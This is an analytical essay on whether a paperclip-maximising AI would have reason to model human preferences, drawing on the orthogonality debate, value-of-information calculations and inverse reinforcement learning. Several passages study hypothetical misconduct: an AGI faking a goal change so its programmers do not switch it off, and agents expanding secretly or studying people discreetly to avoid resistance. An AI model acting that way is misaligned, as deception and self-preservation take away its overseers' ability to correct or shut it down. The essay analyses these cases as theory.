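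Another is the memory and processing that a goal requires. Suppose the maximiser's definition of "paperclip" includes a clause about clips made of some exotic material. Storing the clause uses memory that could otherwise help to make 50 more clips. The clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever affecting a decision, and if it does, 10 million clips will be at stake. Keeping it therefore gains 10 clips in expectation and loses 50, so the agent deletes it. This removes a minor part of the goal, but it wouldn't replace paperclips with something else.

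The other two factors involve other agents. Potential partners might refuse to deal with an agent whose goals they distrust (Bostrom calls this social signalling), or they might prefer it to have different goals. Either could give the agent reason to adopt goals they find acceptable.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this into a story about a paperclip maximiser. When the machine reaches human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would later break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. Later it gives a third of the weight to human flourishing, and it makes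 its code easier to read so that people can verify the change.

A paperclip maximiser might make more clips if it came to care about its programmers' desires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can make 10 million clips if it stays switched on, but the programmers have a 90% chance of switching it off if it wants only clips. If it really gives half its weight to their desires, the risk falls to 10%, but it spends half its resources on satisfying them. Its expected output would rise from 1 million clips to 4.5 million.

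| Choice | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the original goal openly | 0.1 × 10 million = 1 million |
| Really change the goal | 0.9 × 5 million = 4.5 million |
| Pretend to change it, with no risk of discovery | 0.9 × 10 million = 9 million |

Pretending to change its goal is the agent's best option if it works. If the programmers are more likely than not to see through the pretence and switch the agent off, really changing the goal is better. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to look for hard-to-fake evidence that the goal has changed. In their story, the machine eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for a hidden program that its earlier self might have planted to restore the old goal.

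An agent that changed its goal in this way would come to share human preferences, though its original reason for the change would have been entirely instrumental. It could hardly choose the right change without first representing what its programmers want and fear. It would therefore have a reason to model human preferences even before its goal changed, which counts against the second claim, that the agent has no reason of any kind to do so.

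Miller and colleagues argue that an agent would change its own goal mostly when three conditions hold: it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. Miller and colleagues expect a dominant agent to keep its goal because it doesn't care how others will treat it. An agent that faces a few powerful others would probably make some changes. If many equally advanced agents competed so fiercely that a slight disadvantage was fatal, and they couldn't agree to compete less, the survivors would replace almost everything in their original goals with whatever made other agents treat them well.

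The 2020 paper presents its cases as refuting the strong orthogonality thesis but not the weak one. Its strong thesis is that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in *any* environment. Its weak thesis is that for more or less any combination, there is *some* environment that makes it possible. Yudkowsky uses the terms differently. His strong form is about whether wanting paperclips makes an agent less efficient, which the paper doesn't test. A maximiser's goal may be unstable if people can switch it off, but it is stable if nobody can threaten the maximiser, and that second case satisfies the paper's weak thesis.

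Partly giving up a goal can also endanger it. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, in which each agent gives half its weight to each product. The two agents then meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both agree, because peace will bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. This is the worst possible result by the paperclip maximiser's original goal, though each step was an improvement by the goal it had at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have added a rule against any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. But its ally would trust it less if its loyalty to thumbtacks were conditional.

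In a blunter example from Häggström, a far more powerful AI captures the maximiser and reads its source code. It offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if the maximiser will change its goal to preserving ecosystems. Otherwise it will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser calculates that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it gives up its goal. Häggström notes that this outcome may depend on the agent's theory of rational choice, since an agent following functional decision theory, a recent proposal, seems likely to refuse to give in to such threats.

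In these cases the agent learns nothing that shows paperclips are a bad goal. The cases arise only if someone with power over the agent wants it to have a different goal and can tell whether it has complied.

### Moral facts

Another objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that killing people for paperclips is wrong, and would therefore stop. Häggström shows that this requires three things to be true: objective moral facts exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them is bound to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

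Many internalists hold a weaker view. Some think that judging an act to be wrong always gives a person *some* motive against it, which other desires may outweigh. Suppose the maximiser acquired a reluctance to kill each person that was as strong as its desire for 1,000 paperclips. It would spare someone if that meant making 900 fewer paperclips, but kill them if it meant making 1,100 fewer. It would no longer be a paperclip maximiser, but it would still be dangerous. Other internalists say that moral judgements motivate people only insofar as they are practically rational, in a sense that covers more than skill at reaching goals. On that view, the maximiser could know that killing is wrong and have no motive against it, but it would be irrational.

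Bostrom answers the strong form. He is willing to suppose that there are moral facts, that every fully rational agent would understand them, and that anyone who fully understood them would act on them. Even then, an agent could be flawless at prediction and planning but lack another faculty needed for full rationality or for fully understanding the moral facts. Similarly, a person who had never felt pain might learn to predict very accurately what others will do to avoid it.

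This shows that a superintelligence unmoved by moral facts is conceivable even if strong internalism is true. Moral facts would dislodge the paperclip goal only if it were impossible to build a very good planner that couldn't grasp them in the way that motivates. Nobody has shown that this is impossible. An agent does need to know which acts people believe are wrong in order to predict them, but it can learn that as a fact about them.

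Even a maximiser that converted to the true morality might not care what people want. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells agents to maximise pleasure, is the true morality. The agent would then have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter into the arrangement that feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains do this poorly, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom considers a compromise that sets aside the Milky Way for people and uses the other galaxies to maximise pleasure. The first claim would fail on moral grounds only if the true morality both motivated the agent and gave weight to human preferences.

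### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) try to reach a similar result from the meaning of "intelligence". The usual argument that AI threatens human survival combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They argue that the premise about control needs *general* intelligence, the full range of human abilities or better. The orthogonality thesis needs only *instrumental* intelligence, skill at reaching goals, which is what Bostrom means by the word. If so, the premises use "intelligence" in different senses and the argument is invalid. If both premises use the same sense, Müller and Cannon say, at least one of them is false. They accept that purely instrumental AI could still do a lot of damage.

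The paperclip maximiser faces the same dilemma. If it has every human ability to a higher degree, it can reason about ethics and question its goal. If it can't do this, it may be too limited to take over anything. Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Those who fear AI readily suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or notice that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They never suppose that it might think that killing everyone is bad or that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Müller and Cannon object that the line between the thoughts the AI is, and is not, supposed to have "seems to be arbitrary".

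Häggström replies that the AI could certainly consider these moral propositions but might not accept them, since intelligence includes the ability to reject what is false. A more intelligent agent is less likely, for example, to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, is false.

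That reading isn't what people mean when they call killing bad, so Häggström also considers meanings that don't depend on the AI's goal, such as "breaks more of the Ten Commandments". The AI could agree that killing everyone breaks more commandments and kill them anyway, because obeying the commandments isn't part of its goal. The ability to reason about ethics therefore gives the AI no reason to change its goal unless there is a moral truth that motivates whoever learns it. General intelligence doesn't support the objection unless the Tall Order is also true.

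The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. It would have been following a rule like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The planner with a free slot for its utility function avoids this problem, because new facts change its predictions but not the function in the slot. But a mind that doesn't separate its goal from its predictions in this way could behave as Lindenfors suggested.

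People are minds of that kind, and Müller and Cannon are right that people reconsider their goals. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of orthogonality needs it to be true that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system can have, and human reflection looks like an example. A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's argument, thought instead that people who reason about ethics are weighing some of their desires against others, many of which come from social instincts. Such reasoning can't create a desire from nothing. If somebody says it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, listeners will ask why, and the answer has to connect with something they already care about.

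If that is right, a mind with one desire has no other desire to weigh against it. Bostrom gives a similar explanation of people who decide to have a child they don't yet care about but expect to love for its own sake. They may already value becoming the kind of person who loves someone in that way. Changes in what people value would be evidence about the maximiser only if some of those changes did not depend on desires people already had.

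### An agent that has to work out what "paperclip" means

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) makes his case without appealing to moral facts that motivate. He starts from the vagueness of the goal. It is unclear whether "paperclips" includes staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they snap when used, simulated clips, or clips that could never hold paper because the agent has turned all the paper into clips. A programmer couldn't settle every such question in advance, so Petersen argues that the agent would have to learn its final goal.

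Petersen argues that an agent could learn what its final goal is, since people do something of this kind. When Scrooge comes to value company more than cash, it is hard to say whether he has changed his final goal or found out what his vague wish to be happy involved. The difficulty is that an agent learning a goal needs a standard for getting it right, and meeting that standard then looks like its real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning that the agent looks for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best. Coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself, but it can still rule some goals out. For example, an agent that believes a material doesn't exist can't coherently aim to make clips from it.

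Coherence alone doesn't make an agent good. Petersen accepts that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. He therefore adds several more steps:

1. A coherent agent's plans have to fit with its goals at later times. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who is as indifferent to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man and so books surgery without anaesthetic. When Tuesday comes she will want to cancel, so on Monday she has to hire thugs to drag her there. She is at war with herself.
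2. Software can copy, merge and rewrite itself, so for an AI there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor that carries on its goal.
3. The line is no sharper looking backwards. The agent's human designers are predecessors whose goals it carries on, so it should interpret "paperclip" in the light of what they wanted. They wanted *useful* paperclips.
4. The designers carry on other people's goals in their turn. An agent that looks for coherence among everyone's goals is, on Petersen's account, reasoning ethically.

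The third step is the weakest. A maximiser has a reason to make its successors want paperclips, since they will then make more of them, but no similar reason to adopt what its predecessors wanted. It may know exactly why its designers ordered paperclips, but that knowledge will determine what it should make only if its goal already refers to their intentions.

Petersen himself concedes that the argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to need no learning. If programmers could specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip precisely, and an agent with that goal could become superintelligent, he thinks that "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and points out that the whole chain is much less plausible than its parts. (Six independent claims that were each 80% likely would all be true only 26% of the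 time.)

His argument does reveal a reason to study people that doesn't depend on their power. Suppose the agent's goal is to make whatever its designers would have called a paperclip. To find out whether a 20-nanometre clip counts, it has to model how they use the word and perhaps what they want clips for. Even a dominant agent would have to do this, but it would still have no reason to give weight to the designers' other wishes. Its goal would become an ethical one only if it were so open that the agent could settle what the goal was only by consulting everyone's purposes.

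### Learning that changes the agent's concepts

Even a precise definition of "paperclip" can fail if the agent stops describing the world in the terms the definition uses. Taylor raised this translation problem as an objection to the strong form of orthogonality, but it also threatens the goal's stability. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it a crisis that the agent must resolve before it can plan for its goals.

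Suppose the agent's first model of the world contains objects, some of which are paperclips, and its new model contains only particles. The agent now has to decide which arrangements of particles count as paperclips. One translation of its goal counts anything with the shape and proportions of a paperclip, while another counts anything that would hold ten sheets of paper together. Both give the same result for every clip the agent has ever made. But the agent would turn a kilogram of steel into an enormous number of microscopic clips under the first, and into perhaps a thousand ordinary ones under the second. It can't use its old goal to choose between them, because that goal never specified whether a paperclip has to be able to hold paper.

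William Gillis (2016) bases an objection on this in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*. People survive great changes in how they see the world, and Gillis thinks this is because they have no single fixed utility function. The person who gets coffee in the morning is in some ways a different agent from the one who goes for a walk in the evening. People also carry imitations of other people's perspectives, and some of these influence their own values. When a new idea upsets one part of the mind, other parts absorb it, and the person's values shift a little.

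Gillis infers that any mind able to do pioneering science, or to work out that human minds exist and how they behave, must be open to such drift. A maximiser that held firmly to paperclips couldn't think radically enough to model people correctly or exploit an unexpected discovery, so people would probably notice it in time and destroy it. A maximiser that could do these things would first have drifted towards some other goal. If this were right, no agent could both understand people deeply and keep wanting paperclips.

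The inference holds only if the human way of surviving such crises is the only way. Gillis states this condition but doesn't prove it. De Blanc treats these crises as a technical problem. He argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for carrying a goal over into a new ontology, and he tries several approaches on concrete examples. Bostrom likewise expects that an agent with a new ontology might change how it represents its goal to carry it over. Neither claims to have a general solution, so some drift in what counts as a paperclip is a real possibility.

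Even if the agent's goal drifts, it may not drift towards concern for people. Gillis suspects that minds may be drawn towards certain common goals, such as keeping as many options open as possible, and says the resulting agent might have a "weirdly alien" utility function. Such an agent could be as indifferent to human wishes as the original. To become concerned for people, it would need something like the human habit of absorbing the values of the minds one imitates, and Gillis offers only a small hope of that.

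Much of what the agent could usefully learn about people wouldn't cause a crisis anyway. The factory agent used the way Northern's owner had treated customers before to predict how she would ration her wire, and its concepts of wire and clips didn't change. Discoveries in fundamental physics are more likely to threaten the meaning of "paperclip" than anything the agent could learn about her.

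## Working out what knowledge of human preferences is worth to the agent

If the agent still wants only paperclips after all its learning, it will study people only when it expects more paperclips as a result. The value of information is the number of paperclips the agent can expect if it learns a fact before choosing, minus the number it can expect if it chooses without learning it.

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to expand its factory. If it expands and people tolerate this, it makes 1,000,000 paperclips. If it expands and people don't tolerate this, they shut the factory down before it has made any. If it stays small, nobody minds and it makes 500,000. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that people would tolerate the expansion.

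If it has to choose without knowing more, it expands, because 0.7 × 1,000,000 = 700,000 is better than 500,000. If it can find out first, it expands when people would tolerate that and otherwise stays small:

0.7 × 1,000,000 + 0.3 × 500,000 = 850,000

So the knowledge is worth 150,000 paperclips. The whole gain comes from the 30% of cases in which an ignorant agent would have expanded and lost everything.

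Bostrom notes two consequences of defining the value of information in this way. It is never negative, and it is zero for any fact that will never affect a decision. Both follow from comparing two sums, where k is a possible answer, P(k) is its probability, and U(a, k) is the number of paperclips the agent gets from act a if k is the answer:

- choosing now: maxₐ Σₖ P(k) × U(a, k)
- choosing after learning: Σₖ P(k) × maxₐ U(a, k)

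The agent picks one act for all the answers in the first sum, and an act for each answer in the second. Since it could still pick the same act every time, it can't expect to do worse in the second. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) adds that with two possible answers, the gain is zero only if both would lead to the same act or the agent is already certain which it will get.

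### Where the answer flips

The 150,000 depends on how unsure the agent is. Suppose also that building a good enough model of people uses wire and computing time that could otherwise make 10,000 paperclips.

| Chance that people tolerate expansion | Choosing now | Choosing after learning | Worth of knowing | After the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 500,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
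| 50% | 500,000 | 750,000 | 250,000 | 240,000 |
| 70% | 700,000 | 850,000 | 150,000 | 140,000 |
| 98% | 980,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 99% | 990,000 | 995,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| People cannot stop it | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | −10,000 |

Knowledge of human preferences is most valuable when the agent sees a 50% chance that people would let it grow, because it is then least sure what to do. Above 98%, acquiring that knowledge takes more resources than it gains. The same is true below 2%, where the agent is nearly sure that people would shut it down if it grew, so it would stay small anyway.

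An agent that puts the chance of tolerance at 1% has little reason to learn more about people, but it has an excellent reason to keep what it knows. If it forgot and went back to thinking the chance was 70%, it would expand and make 10,000 paperclips on average instead of 500,000. The value of information measures only how much the next fact would help, and the agent may have no use for another fact about people because the ones it has already settle its decision.

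The table also assumes that the model is always right. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time, both when people would tolerate expansion and when they would resist it. In 56% of cases it correctly predicts tolerance, and the agent expands and makes 1,000,000 clips. In 38% it predicts resistance, sometimes wrongly, and the agent makes 500,000. In the remaining 6% it wrongly predicts tolerance, and the agent expands and makes nothing. The average is 750,000 clips, so this model is worth 50,000 clips.

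A model that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing to the agent, because even when it predicts resistance, the chance of tolerance is still 50%, which gives the agent no reason to prefer staying small. To offset a cost of 10,000, the model has to be right at least 72% of the time. A crude model of what people want can therefore be useless to an agent even when an accurate one would be very valuable.

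The agent has a reason to find out what people want if four conditions hold:

1. What people do affects how many paperclips it gets.
2. It is uncertain what they will do.
3. It could act differently depending on the answer.
4. Learning the answer costs less than it gains.

Each condition rules out one way the figure could be zero or below. If people can't stop the factory, expanding yields 1,000,000 clips whatever they want. If the agent is already certain of their reaction, it has nothing to learn. If it can't stay small, say because the small factory is about to lose its site, knowing that people will resist saves no clips. And if the agent is 99% sure of their reaction and asking uses up 10,000 clips, the first three conditions hold but asking still loses it a net 5,000.

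Strictly, the third condition includes the first, since an answer can't change the best act if people make no difference to the outcome. The first is worth stating separately because it is the one an agent can make false by becoming more powerful.

### When it is better not to know

In practice, knowledge can leave an agent worse off, usually because of the resources it takes. Bostrom lists time, effort, storage and processing. He also observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. For example, a maximiser that could hire an honest lobbyist might not study the town council itself.

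Bostrom also warns that the formal model assumes knowledge has no value for its own sake. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who would rather not learn beforehand who the villain is. The assumption fails for many people but holds for the paperclip maximiser, which values only paperclips.

A more serious problem for the maximiser is that asking can change the answer. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. A survey about a much larger factory may lead some people who would never have noticed the expansion to organise against it. Suppose the survey lowers the chance of tolerance from 70% to 40%. The agent can then expect 0.4 × 1,000,000 + 0.6 × 500,000 = 700,000, the same as if it had expanded without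 asking. If the survey would lower the chance any further, the agent should not send it. This gives the agent more reason to study people discreetly, from records or at a distance, than to avoid studying them.

The standard model also assumes that agents can't see each other's internal workings. Programmers who can inspect the agent's memory might switch it off on finding a detailed file about which of them would take a bribe, even if it had never used the file. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick without evidence. Someone then offers you a note, 90% reliable, naming the box with the dollar. If you ignore the note, you can expect the full dollar. If you read it, you will follow it and expect 90 cents. Knowledge is harmful here because the psychologist placed the dollar to match the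 choice you would have made without it.

Finally, Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the agent will revise its beliefs properly and then pick the best act. If Gillis is right to suspect that minds absorb the values of the people they model, this assumption fails. Suppose there is a 20% risk that studying people would turn the agent away from paperclips altogether, so that it made none. Its expected output would then fall from 850,000 to 680,000, and it would do better to expand without studying them. The break-even risk is about 18%. So an agent that feared for its goal could have a reason to avoid understanding people too well, but only if the risk were considerable.

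### From a rising agent to a dominant one

The chance that people would "tolerate" the expansion depends on both what they want and what they can do, and we need to separate the two to see what happens as the agent grows stronger. Suppose there is always a 30% chance that people will object strongly enough to try to shut the factory down, but they are less likely to succeed the stronger the agent is.

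| Chance that people succeed if they try | Expanding without knowing | Choosing after learning | Worth of knowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 700,000 | 850,000 | 150,000 |
| 80% | 760,000 | 850,000 | 90,000 |
| 60% | 820,000 | 850,000 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 850,000 | 850,000 | 0 |
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Knowing whether people want to fight stops being useful to the agent well before it is dominant. Once people have no better than an even chance of winning, the agent would expand even if it were sure they would fight.

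That result depends on the agent having only two options, and a clever agent would look for others. Let it also be able to expand secretly, which nobody will notice but which yields only 950,000 clips. It would now like to expand openly if people don't mind and secretly if they do, for an average of 985,000. When people have a 10% chance of stopping an open expansion, expanding openly without knowing yields 970,000, so the knowledge is still worth 15,000. With a modelling cost of 10,000, it pays until their chance of success falls to about 8%. (The secret option also makes knowledge less valuable to a weak agent, which can play safe by hiding everything. At a 100% chance of being stopped, knowing is worth 35,000 instead of 150,000.)

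Higher stakes can also preserve the agent's reason to model human preferences, even when people are very unlikely to stop it. Consider a nearly dominant agent that can make 500 billion clips within limits people accept and a trillion beyond them, with a one-in-a-million chance that people would both object and win. Finding out whether they would is worth a millionth of the 500 billion clips it could still make by staying within the limits, or 500,000 clips. If finding out uses resources that could have made 10,000 clips, the agent should still do it, unless the chance is below one in 50 million.

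For a truly dominant agent, though, knowledge of human preferences is worth nothing, however much is at stake. Bostrom lists several reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, including that it foresees no use for the technology or that developing it would take too many resources for the benefit. Those two reasons would also apply to a model of human preferences, unless the agent could learn something from studying people about other minds it might one day meet. The agent does need to establish that it is dominant, but that mostly means knowing what people can do. For example, it has to know whether they can reach the power supply, but if they can't, it doesn't need to know whether they want to.

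A paperclip maximiser might even discard a model of human preferences that it had built while gaining power. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A maximiser that no longer had anyone to predict could similarly reuse the memory that held the model, although it would first have to be confident that it would never need the model again.

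So the claim that the agent has no reason to model human preferences may be true in its final stage but badly wrong earlier. Whether it reaches that stage may depend on how well it understood people before then.

### Preferences, or only behaviour?

A defender of the claim could also reply that in all of these calculations the agent only needed to predict whether people would shut the factory down, which is a fact about behaviour. The agent could predict this from how other towns had treated other factories, without any idea of what the people in those towns wanted.

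For a single decision that reply is a good one. It becomes less convincing as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a town council has ten possible sites for a new mill, and the agent wants to predict which the council would choose from any shortlist. There are 1,013 shortlists of two or more sites. The agent could store 1,013 separate predictions, or it could store the council's ranking of the ten sites and read off the highest one on the list. The ranking is a preference, and it is a far more compact way to hold the same predictions. It also covers shortlists that the council has never seen. (It works only if the council is fairly consistent. If adding a bad site to the list changed which of the good ones it picked, the agent would have to store the exceptions as well.)

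The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a general method of this kind the intentional stance. Armstrong's *Preferences as an instinctive stance* quotes the steps. You treat the thing you want to predict as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its position and purpose, and then what it ought to want, and you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Armstrong contrasts this with treating something as matter that obeys physical laws, which works well for predicting planets but not the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go.

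Applying the method to the council shows why the agent needs to model the council's beliefs as well as its preferences. A council that hates noise will still approve a noisy mill if it thinks the mill is quiet. An agent that had recorded only past votes would have trouble predicting how the councillors will react when they first hear the machines.

Computer scientists have a more formal version, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function, which gives numbers to situations or actions, and learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to extract the reward function from an agent's behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that many reward functions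 fit the same behaviour. A function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because then no choice is a mistake. They suggested preferring the reward function that makes the observed behaviour stand out most clearly from the alternatives.

The inference always needs an assumption about how people's preferences produce their behaviour. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most methods use one of three. The simplest is that people choose perfectly. Another, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its value, so they choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. If a council with two options picks the quiet mill nine times out of ten, this assumption implies that it values the quiet mill more than the other option by ln 9, or about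 2.2 units.

Given such an assumption, more varied evidence helps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows, for one such model of choice, that observing the same preferences in sufficiently different environments narrows down the reward function. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward function may be wrong too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody will realistically eliminate either the ambiguity about the reward function or the errors in the assumed model of choice, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

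### Why the ambiguity matters less to a paperclip maximiser

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a stronger result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They drop the assumption that people are rational, or irrational in some known way, and suppose that the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The behaviour is then π = p(R), and the observer has to infer p and R from π.

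It can't be done from π alone, because for any behaviour and any reward function there is some planner that connects them. Take a council that approves every quiet project and rejects every noisy one. These descriptions all fit:

- It wants quiet and is good at getting what it wants.
- It wants noise and reliably picks whatever is worst by its own standards.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

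When several theories fit the facts, the usual remedy is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that this doesn't help. The fixed rule is about as short as a description can be. Describing the council as wanting noise takes only slightly more code than describing it as wanting quiet, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. They also conjecture that the sensible description is *more* complicated than the silly ones. That would be false if what people really want were part of the shortest explanation of what they do, but even then simplicity would barely favour quiet over noise. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation.

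The result assumes an observer that can already predict everything the person will do, so it doesn't rule out the kind of model a paperclip maximiser would need. An agent that wants to *satisfy* the council has a real problem, because if it settles on the wrong description of what the council wants, it will build the noisiest mill it can. A paperclip maximiser with the same wrong description would still predict every vote correctly and submit a plan for a quiet mill, so its mistake would lose it no paperclips.

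One of the paper's examples is an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which irrelevant information, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. Anyone who wants to serve these people has to work out how far the price they name reflects what the goods are worth to them, but a maximiser that sells them chocolates to pay for wire only has to know which numbers will make them pay more.

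Some of the ambiguity does matter to real agents, because they don't begin with perfect predictions. If the council has voted on only five projects, "wants quiet" and "wants to protect house prices" might both fit those votes but imply different votes on the sixth. If the sixth project is the maximiser's mill, it has a reason to find out which description is right, though it needn't choose between descriptions that imply the same result for every vote the council could cast.

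*Preferences as an instinctive stance* also raises a doubt about the compactness argument. People find it easy to predict each other from their wants because they can use their own minds as a model. For an agent without a similar mind, predicting behaviour from wants might be more complicated than using some other method. According to the essay, such an agent might predict and manipulate people perfectly "and still conclude that humans are fully rational". Its model might contain nothing a person would recognise as a list of what people want.

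The agent models human preferences if it holds information that predicts how people rank outcomes. The prediction is worth the same 150,000 paperclips whether it comes from a tidy ranking or from a billion numbers that nobody can interpret. But if it comes from the numbers, someone who inspects the agent for signs that it understands human wishes could easily miss them.

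## Testing the estimate against theorems and game-playing systems

The argument that knowing about people would help a maximiser make more paperclips has so far relied on examples of factories with invented numbers. A famous theorem seems to make those numbers unnecessary. Conant and Ashby (1970) published it as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, and readers often take the title to mean that any agent that controls a system must contain a model of it. If that were right, a maximiser that successfully managed a town would have to model the townspeople, however much wire that took.

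### What the good regulator theorem proves

In the theorem, a system is in state S, a regulator makes response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby's example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where the bird and the gun belong to the system and the hunter's brain is the regulator. A regulator is good if it keeps the variation in outcomes as small as possible, as measured by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always makes the same response to the same state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

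The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. So all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without changing the result.

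Conant and Ashby call R a model of S because the function h connects them, which is a very weak sense of "model". By this definition, a factory that runs its night shift when the town is calm and stops when the town is angry would have a model of the town. So would a factory with thick walls that runs every night regardless, because h can assign the same response to every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. Low entropy also isn't the maximiser's goal, since a factory could achieve it by never making a clip and so keeping its output constant.

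The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, but when the system includes people, most of the work is finding out that state. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues replace the theorem with one about how an observer could interpret the agent. Conant and Ashby's own claim was more careful than their title suggests, since they allowed that some equally good regulators are not models but are needlessly complicated.

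*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* also describes a situation in which an agent does need a model. The agent learns something and must choose what to store before it finds out which decision it faces. Because storage takes resources, it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.

The earlier factory makes 1,000,000 clips if it expands and people tolerate this, and none if it expands and they don't. If staying small always yields 500,000, the agent only has to remember whether the chance of tolerance is above 50%. But if staying small could yield anything up to 1,000,000, and the agent learns the figure after it has surveyed the town, it has to remember the chance itself. If it forgot whether the chance was 62% or 63%, it wouldn't know what to do when staying small yields 625,000, because expanding would yield an average of 620,000 in the first case and 630,000 in the second.

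The essay proves that if the possible decisions are varied enough to separate any two states of belief in this way, an ideal agent must store at least the equivalent of its full probability distribution over the system, which is a model in the ordinary sense. The agent in the example wants only clips, so one final goal is enough if its circumstances vary. However, people's reactions must matter to some of its decisions, which is also one of the four conditions for studying them at all.

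### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that agents that are good at a wide range of long tasks must have an internal representation of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without any internal representation of it.

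The environment is a fully observed Markov process, so the agent always sees which of a finite number of states it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives goals made up of simple steps, such as "eventually reach this state" or "make sure the next state is that one". A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a set of such sequences, any one of which achieves the goal. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. This bounds its regret, meaning how far it falls short of an ideal agent.

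The theorem is that anyone who can watch how such an agent responds to different goals can estimate every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

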